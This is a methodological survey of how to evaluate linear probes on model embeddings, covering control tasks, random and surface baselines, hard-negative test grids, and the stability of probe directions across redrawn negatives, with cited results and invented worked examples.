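In *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026) probed BERT's hidden states for words that refer to time, space, causality or characters in the opening chapters of *Pride and Prejudice*. They suggest a similar control for future work, a baseline that uses only part of speech. Such a baseline could do well on character words, which are usually nouns or pronouns.

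### Control tasks and random vectors

The best-known control probes come from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They wanted to know whether a probe reads a property from the vectors or learns the task by memorising which word has which label. For a probe that assigns one of 45 part-of-speech tags, their control task gives each distinct word a random tag and uses that tag wherever the word occurs. The tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

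They tested ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a vector based on the whole sentence.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The linear probe and the network are almost equally accurate on the real task. The network is much better at memorising random tags, though even the linear probe learned 71% of them. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the network's small advantage on the real task may come from its greater capacity rather than from finding more information in the vectors.

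A control task is much less useful for a probe on embedding rows than for one on running text. Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe can beat chance on a control task only for test words that also occurred in training. Most test words in running text did, but a word list contains each word once, and a lemma-grouped split keeps even variants of the test words out of training. Any probe then scores 0.5 on the control task, so selectivity only measures how far the probe scores above chance on the real task. Shuffling labels within bins is more informative because the shuffled labels stay related to frequency, length and form.

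*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control tasks measure only the probe. Its method trains a prompt that makes the language model itself name the tag, instead of training a classifier. This method was 74.48% accurate on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones, although other tests suggested that it learned little on its own. The paper explains that a pretrained representation may help with random labels too, so the control score may not depend on the probe alone.

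Another common control keeps the labels and replaces the vectors with random numbers. Bei and colleagues did this for their 5,088 annotated words, drawing numbers with the same variance as BERT's. The probe was 94% accurate on BERT's vectors and 47% accurate on the random ones. The gap is less impressive than it looks, because 70% of the words belonged to the class "others", so always answering "others" would have been 23 points more accurate than the probe on random vectors.

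The random vectors removed word identity as well as narrative meaning. Each occurrence of a word got its own random vector, so the control probe couldn't recognise words from its training data, while the probe on BERT's vectors could. For instance, 11 of the 25 examples of causality were the word "for", and the rest were occurrences of just six other words. Giving every occurrence of a word the same random vector would have tested how much of the score came from recognising words.

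The untrained matrix is a natural random baseline for embedding rows, and probes by He and colleagues scored at chance on it. But like Sutton and Cristianini's random vectors, it encodes neither meaning nor frequency, so the rise in probe scores during training includes whatever the model learned about surface properties.

### Comparing a probe with a surface baseline

A probe usually beats shuffled labels much more easily than it beats a good surface baseline. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), the task was to identify which of ten emotions a short description conveys. A probe trained on shuffled labels was 10.6% accurate, about the same as guessing. A probe on the model's token embeddings was 54.5% accurate, about 44 points higher, but a classifier that used only weighted word counts did just as well, at 54.6%. The best probe on hidden states reached 63.6%.

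*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe on hidden states as evidence about the model only if it beats both always guessing the most common answer and a classifier that uses the text of the question. It reports the probe's lead over the stronger of these two baselines. The equivalent for a word probe is its lead over the metadata-only probe or the matched random category, whichever does better.

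The rule can reject a probe that does detect the concept. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) describes three probes that use a sentence's embedding to predict how many separate statements it contains. Longer sentences usually contain more statements, and token count alone had a correlation of 0.810 with the true number, which was higher than for two of the three probes. With token count held constant, the probes still had correlations of 0.40 to 0.49. The two weaker probes had detected something beyond length but were worse at measuring length.

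So the better question is whether the vectors add anything to the surface properties, and Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, give it an exact form. Let T be the label, R the vector, and c(R) a control variable that can be worked out from the vector. They define the gain as

gain = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

H(T | X) is the uncertainty about the label that remains when X is known, and a probe's average log loss on held-out data estimates it. If c(R) stands for frequency, length and the other surface properties, the gain is the information about the concept that the vector adds to those properties. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, guessing has a loss of 1 bit. If a probe using only the surface properties had a loss of 0.8 bits and a probe on the vectors had a loss of 0.5 bits, the estimated gain would be 0.8 − 0.5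 = 0.3 bits.

In theory the gain can't be negative, since c(R) contains nothing that R lacks. But the estimated gain can be negative if the probe on the vectors extracts length or frequency badly, as with the sentence embeddings. Giving the second probe both the vector and the surface properties reduces this problem.

Pimentel and colleagues measured the gain of BERT's hidden states over embeddings that ignore context. For part of speech, they found a gain in only five of 11 languages. Their definition of information includes everything that any function could extract, however complicated. Every token has a different row, so the row identifies the token, and the token determines whether the word is on the list of animals. By this definition, even a table of random numbers contains complete information about the list. A trained table differs in how easily a simple probe can extract the information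 and apply it to new words. Pimentel and colleagues say that researchers still need a formal definition of that ease.

### The objection that no baseline is enough

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, argue that no available baseline can show that embeddings contain linguistic structure. In their first experiment, a small neural network had to identify a neighbouring word from one word's hidden state in BERT. From BERT's best layer, it identified the next word 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2%, compared with about 12% or less from the input layer. A probe for grammar could therefore succeed by recovering the neighbouring words and itself learning the grammar. They call this the context-only hypothesis and ask anyone claiming to find linguistic structure to rule it out.

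Kunz and Kuhlmann then examine four kinds of baseline. Random vectors and random labels test only how well a probe memorises. A model's input embeddings carry no information about neighbouring words, so hidden states could beat them without encoding any grammar. An untrained network does mix in information about neighbouring words, but a trained one may beat it only because it preserves that information better. The ideal baseline would be the same vector with only the property under study removed. They doubt that anyone can build this baseline without already understanding the model, and suggest describing embeddings as containing features that are more or less helpful for a task.

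The general argument applies to embedding rows, but their specific hypothesis doesn't, because a row is the same in every sentence. An ideal random category would match animal names in every property except naming animals, but a researcher can match only properties they have thought of and can measure. He and colleagues matched six properties and left out part of speech.

One reason for doubting probes was that networks with random weights often scored nearly as well as trained ones. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) offer a partial reply in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*. They suspected the datasets, so they examined 17 that researchers commonly use to probe hidden states for grammar and meaning. They found that many test items also appeared in the training data with a single label, so a probe could answer them from memory. In one part-of-speech dataset,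 this was true of 90% of the test items.

They removed these items and scored the probes again. On that dataset, a linear probe on BERT's vectors fell from about 94% to 80%, while the same probe on a randomly initialised BERT fell from about 63% to 26%, so the gap grew from 31 points to 54. Trained models also clearly outperformed randomly initialised ones on most of the other filtered datasets. The exceptions included a test of whether two words are grammatically linked, where linear probes scored about 64% on both kinds of network. Ray Choudhury and Kalra caution against extending their findings to datasets they didn't study.

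Removing the repeated items shows that trained vectors contain something useful that random ones lack. It doesn't show what that is, since a trained BERT could produce the same gap just by preserving the neighbouring words better. The lemma-grouped split is the equivalent control for word lists. With no variants of training words in the test set, He and colleagues' probes still had a median of 0.841 on trained rows and 0.500 on random ones. Memorised spellings therefore can't explain most of the difference, but part of speech might explain some of it.

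## Testing one probe against several negative sets

The controls that He and colleagues ran don't show whether an animal probe can tell animals from plants, or from other nouns of similar frequency. To find out, a researcher has to test the probe on those words and compare it with probes trained on different negatives. The invented table for animals and plants was a small example of this, with three training sets and three test sets.

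### Setting up the grid

Each row of the grid is a probe trained with random, matched, or hard negatives, or a mixture of the three. Each column is a set of test negatives. The researcher splits the positives into training and test words once and uses that split in every row.

Each pool of negatives needs its own train/test split, made before any fitting. If a word is in two pools ("fern" could be in both the random sample and the plant list), it has to be on the same side of the split in both. The rows should also have equal numbers of training negatives and the same class weights. Otherwise the random row could score higher just because it has more training words. If only 60 plant names are available for training, the comparison needs a random row with 60 words, though the researcher can add another with 5,000.

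*Understanding Hard Negatives in Noise Contrastive Estimation* (2021) compares several kinds of training negatives but uses a single test. It trains systems to retrieve the entity that a text refers to, using random negatives, hard negatives, or a mixture of the two. For one architecture, the right entity was among the top 64 in 81.80% of test cases after training on random negatives and in 84.87% after training on hard ones. With only one test, we can't tell which wrong entities the second system had learned to reject.

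With the positives and the cut-off fixed, a probe has the same recall in every column, so only changes in its false-positive rate affect its balanced accuracy along a row. A probe that accepts 85% of animals, 5% of random words and 70% of plants has a balanced accuracy of 0.90 in the random column and 0.575 in the hard column. Mixed negatives don't need a separate test, because their false-positive rate is a weighted average of the rates for the sets they combine.

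Researchers sometimes collect hard negatives by looking for words that a probe wrongly accepts. These words work for training, but testing on them penalises the probe that supplied them. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) measures how often models that match images with captions score wrong items from different sources below the best correct one. When the wrong items were a model's own top-ten errors, the model scored only 23% to 40% of them below the best correct item when searching for images, and 19% to 46% when searching for captions. Choosing items the model had already got wrong would by itself produce low figures. A fairer test set uses the errors of a probe trained on separate vectors, such as GloVe.

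### Reading the patterns

A probe trained on random negatives may score high on random words and near chance on hard ones, as in the example with 0.90 and 0.575. If its score in the matched column is also low, the probe was probably relying on frequency, part of speech or token form. If that score stays high, the probe is detecting a property that animal words share with plant words but not with most other nouns, such as referring to living things.

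The next step is to compare the scores in the hard column. If the probe trained with plants as negatives does well there, the embeddings separate animals from plants, and the first probe missed the distinction because its training didn't require it. If no probe does well there, either the embeddings don't encode the distinction linearly or the word lists are too short. Refitting with half the training words helps distinguish these two explanations. If the held-out score is higher with the full list than with half of it, more words might raise it further.

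A probe trained only on animals and plants can show the opposite pattern, scoring well on hard negatives and badly on random words. Reporting AUC alongside balanced accuracy helps to find the cause. If AUC is high but balanced accuracy is low, the problem is mostly the cut-off, and if both are low, the problem is the direction.

The mixed row shows whether one boundary works for all the contrasts. If its score is close to the best in every column, a single direction separates animals from plants, from similar nouns and from the rest of the vocabulary. If it scores well below the specialised probes, the contrasts need different directions, and a single linear probe loses accuracy by combining them.

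High scores throughout the grid are the best result, but they apply only to the categories in the columns. A mixed probe trained with plants as negatives and tested on other plants may have learned to recognise plants. Using a neighbouring category, such as fungi, only for testing shows whether the probe can reject a kind of negative it wasn't trained on.

### False positives by category

The hard column is an average over categories, so it can hide a complete failure on one of them. In this invented example, two probes each accept 86% of animals and wrongly accept 24 of 200 hard negatives, so both have a balanced accuracy of 0.87.

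| Test negatives | Words | Accepted by probe A | Accepted by probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 40 | 5 | 20 |
| Foods | 40 | 5 | 1 |
| Body parts | 40 | 5 | 1 |
| Tools | 40 | 5 | 1 |
| Vehicles | 40 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 200 | 24 (12%) | 24 (12%) |

(Invented numbers.)

Probe A makes a few errors in every category, while probe B is nearly perfect on four categories but accepts half the plant words. The average false-positive rate also depends on how many words the researcher happened to find in each category. If half the test words were plants, probe B's rate would be 26% and probe A's would still be about 12%. Without plants, probe B's would be 2.5%.

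Rates for single categories are less certain than the average because they are based on fewer words. One error in 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to 13%, so we can't conclude from the table that probe B is better on tools. Twenty errors in 40 imply a true rate between about 34% and 66%, which is high enough to establish the problem with plants.

### Five kinds of wrong definition

Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, filled two rows of such a grid for sentence encoders, models that turn a whole text into one vector. They trained encoders on 3.3 million pairs of synonyms and definitions from WordNet and Wiktionary, so that a term's vector would lie close to that of its definition. They then made wrong definitions by five rules:

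- antonym flip: replace a key word with its opposite ("a sustained decrease in prices" for "a sustained increase in prices")
- negation: insert "not" after the first verb
- random same-part-of-speech swap: use the definition of a random word with the same part of speech
- prefix swap: as before, but from a word that also shares a prefix, such as "un-"
- type swap: use the definition of a different type of thing, such as a company instead of a city

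The score is the AUC for telling right definitions from wrong ones by their cosine similarity to the term. Two of the encoders differed only in whether training included these wrong definitions as negatives. The table also gives the score for the original encoder, before this training.

| Wrong definitions in the test | Original encoder | Trained without hard negatives | Trained with hard negatives |
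|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym flip | 0.894 | 0.946 | 0.964 |
| Negation | 0.470 | 0.528 | 0.984 |
| Random same-part-of-speech swap | 0.903 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Prefix swap | 0.856 | 0.919 | 0.928 |
| Type swap | 0.453 | 0.472 | 0.976 |

The two trained encoders would have looked equal on a test with only random same-part-of-speech swaps. Averaged over all five rules, the encoder trained with hard negatives scored 0.963 and the one trained without them scored 0.765. The mean hides that almost all of this difference comes from negation and type swaps. The encoder trained without hard negatives scored close to chance on those two kinds of wrong definition and above 0.9 on the other three.

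Hard negatives did not help the encoders find definitions. The correct definition ranked in the top ten for 65.7% of terms without hard negatives and 65.1% with them, perhaps because a collection of dictionary definitions contains few negated or altered ones. Whether a weak result on one negative set matters depends on the words the probe or encoder will be used on.

The type-swap scores are hard to explain. According to the published description, the type swap and the random swap both replace the whole definition with one for another concept, and a change of type should make the error more obvious. Yet the encoder trained without hard negatives scored 0.472 on type swaps and 0.962 on random swaps. The type swaps may have changed less of the text than the description suggests. A few examples of each kind of negative would settle such questions, and would also help readers of a word-probe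 study.

Mohr and colleagues trained and tested with the same five rules, so the high scores in the last column may not extend to a sixth kind of error. They also trained each encoder only once. Their test compares similarities without fitting a probe, so it supports reporting scores by type but does not estimate how probes on embedding rows would score.

### Redrawing the negatives

The grid compares kinds of negatives. A second test measures how much the result depends on the particular words drawn within one kind. The researcher keeps the positives fixed, draws a new set of training negatives, refits the probe, and repeats this many times. The researcher should score every probe on the same test words, so that differences in the scores come from training. Redrawing the test negatives for one fitted probe then separately measures how much its score depends on the choice of test negatives.

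Three comparisons are useful: the spread of the scores, the cosine similarity between the probes' weight vectors, and the words each probe ranks highest in the vocabulary. Ten redraws estimate the standard deviation of the scores to within about 24%, and 100 to within about 7%. If two probes rank 50,000 tokens, their top-100 lists would share 0.2 tokens on average by chance, so an overlap of 60 is a strong sign of agreement. The overlap should exclude words from the training set, because every probe has learned to rank the same training positives highly.

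In *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval*, Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024) made the second comparison for hidden states. They used WordNet and Wikidata, a public database of facts, to collect sentences or images for three concepts. The negatives were random sentences from other Wikipedia articles, or random images. They usually had 200 positives and 200 negatives, and used 80% for training. They drew the negatives ten times and averaged the cosine similarities between the resulting probes over all layers of each model.

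| Model | Sport | Fruit | Motor vehicle | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (text) | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| BERT (text) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| data2vec (images) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| ViT (images) | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.09 |

The last column comes from another experiment by Tětková and colleagues and shows the mean similarity between probes for concepts from different groups, such as a sport and a fruit. They call the directions highly robust. The directions are far more alike than two random directions in 768 dimensions, which typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. But a cosine of 0.59 is an angle of 54 degrees, and even 0.86 is 31 degrees. A researcher who reports the direction itself, or uses it to edit a model, would get noticeably different results from different draws.

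The similarity between the probe directions of unrelated concepts is a better baseline than zero, because anything that separates both concepts from the negatives contributes to both directions. For word probes, this baseline could be much higher. If an animal probe and a tool probe both use random vocabulary entries as negatives, both can separate nouns from everything else, so their directions will partly overlap.

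### How many negatives make a direction stable

A concept activation vector is the weight vector of a linear probe on hidden states. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) kept the positives fixed and let the number N of random negatives grow. They proved that, under mild conditions, the weights of a penalised logistic regression vary around a limit with a variance proportional to 1/N.

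They checked this with 10 to 300 negatives, training 50 probes at each size and repeating the experiment ten times. The variance fell roughly as 1/N for images, tables, text, and images combined with text. The text models were a BERT classifier and SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model, and the vectors again came from hidden layers.

The result gives a rough forecast for the cosine. Write each probe's weights as the limit w∞ plus an error with expected squared length v/N. In many dimensions, the errors of two independent draws are nearly at right angles to each other and to w∞, so

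cosine ≈ ‖w∞‖² / (‖w∞‖² + v/N)

A cosine of 0.59 means that v/N is 0.69 times ‖w∞‖². With ten times as many negatives, the ratio would be 0.069 and the cosine would rise to about 0.94. This assumes that all the disagreement came from which negatives were drawn, though random steps in the fitting can also contribute.

Results calculated from a stable direction can still be unstable. Researchers often use concept activation vectors to calculate the share of a class's examples for which moving along the concept direction would raise the model's score for that class. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of this share often stopped falling as N grew. Some examples have almost no sensitivity to the direction, so a tiny change in the weights flips the sign of that sensitivity. Averaging the share over s independent draws reduced its variance in proportion to 1/s. They therefore recommend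 using one large sample to estimate the direction and averaging over several smaller ones to estimate the share.

The number of accepted words can also change from one draw of negatives to the next if many words score close to the cut-off, and a top-100 list can change if many words score about the same as the hundredth. Reporting how often each word makes the list helps separate words that the probe selects consistently, such as one that appears in 95 of 100 draws, from words that appear in only ten, mostly because of which negatives were drawn.

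If the negatives are random words, using the whole remaining vocabulary removes sampling variation. A list of 47 plant names leaves little to redraw, so the researcher can instead leave out a different fifth of the plants each time, or a whole subcategory such as trees.

Redrawing the negative set many times doesn't strengthen the evidence for a concept. Suppose 100 redraws give a mean balanced accuracy of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.03. A t-test against 0.5 gives t = 6.7, but all 100 scores come from the same animals, and another list of animals might have averaged 0.48. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) found a related problem in *Robust Semantic Interpretability* when they tested whether an image classifier was sensitive to a concept. They paired a concept (textures) with a seemingly unrelated class (great white sharks), so that most significant results would be false. With the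 same sensitivity score, a t-test gave 93% false positives and a test with shuffled labels gave 13%, before correction for multiple tests. They explain that the t-test underestimated how much the scores of meaningless directions vary. Redraws show how stable a result is, but control probes are still needed to show that it exceeds chance.

### Equal accuracy, different directions

Negative sets redrawn from one source can agree closely on a direction that another source would not give. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) learned vectors for the same 32 concepts, such as "ceiling" and "rock", from two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103). For both collections, they used the hidden layers of the same image classifier, trained to recognise scenes.

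The vectors detected their concepts well, with a mean AUC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. But the mean cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was only about 0.08 (0.078 in the text, 0.087 in a table). It was 0.267 for "ceiling" and −0.024 for "rock". Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the low similarity comes from differences in what the two datasets contain. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Because the positives changed along with the negatives, the experiment does not show how much the negatives alone contributed.

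Two probes can point in different directions and still classify nearly all words the same way. Suppose embeddings have a standard deviation of 1 on one axis and 0.1 on another, and the axes are uncorrelated. Probes with w = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71, but their scores have a correlation of 0.995 because the second axis varies too little to affect the scores much.

Two probes can also reach the same accuracy by using different information. Suppose animals and negatives differ by two standard deviations on each of two independent axes, perhaps movement and having a body. A probe that uses only one of the axes has an accuracy of Φ(1) = 0.84, whichever axis it uses. The cosine between the two probes' directions is 0, and they give the same label to only 73% of words.

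The cosine alone cannot separate these cases, but the correlation between the two probes' scores can. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the embedding rows, it is

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

The researcher can score every token with both probes and correlate the results. If the probe directions have a low cosine similarity but the scores correlate highly, the difference is harmless for classification, though it still matters for interpreting the direction or editing with it. If the correlation is also low, the probes have learned different things, and the researcher can usually tell what they are from the words on which the probes disagree.

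Another way to tell is to test each probe on the other source's examples. Tětková and colleagues did this with photographs from Wikimedia and Pascal. For the original data2vec model, probes from the two sources had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.35, but much of what the Wikimedia probes had learned still carried over. In later layers, they were 65% to 85% accurate on Pascal's images, compared with 80% to 90% on Wikimedia's.

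### The missing grid for token embeddings

None of these three studies concerns token embeddings. Tětková and colleagues probed the hidden states of text and image models, Ramaswamy and colleagues probed an image classifier, and Mohr and colleagues compared whole-sentence vectors. As of October 2026, no published study appears to fill the grid for a language model's token embedding matrix or readout matrix while changing only the negatives.

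Two studies of readout rows come close to parts of this grid. He and colleagues' main probes fill one cell for each of their 35 categories, with random negatives in both training and testing. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) estimates concept vectors from Gemma's readout rows, using 70% of the tokens under each WordNet entry. Its baseline pairs each concept with a random parent category, which tests whether the vectors follow WordNet's hierarchy but doesn't test how they depend on the choice of negatives.

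A design like that of He and colleagues could fill part of the hard column without training new probes. The held-out negatives for the animal probe already include tokens for plants, foods and body parts. Counting how many of each the probe misclassifies as animals, and doing the same for every category, would give a 35 × 35 table of false-positive rates. Only the matched, hard and mixed rows would need new probes, each a single logistic regression on a few hundred or a few thousand examples.

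### What to report about the negatives

Readers can't repeat a probe or judge its score without knowing what it had to reject. A report should give

- the source of the negatives: the vocabulary, dictionary, category or model that supplied them, the sampling rule, and a few examples of each kind, or preferably the full list
- the filters: which fragments, special tokens, names and other languages the researcher removed, how they looked for hidden positives, and how many words each step removed
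- the ratio of negatives to positives in training and in testing, with any class weights
- the matching: which properties, with what tolerances, the standardised difference that remained on each, and the positives that had no match
- the number of redraws, what changed in each (training negatives, test negatives or positives), and the spread of the scores, with cosines and score correlations if the direction matters
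- the score for each type of negative: recall once, then the false-positive rate, AUC and number of test words for every type and category
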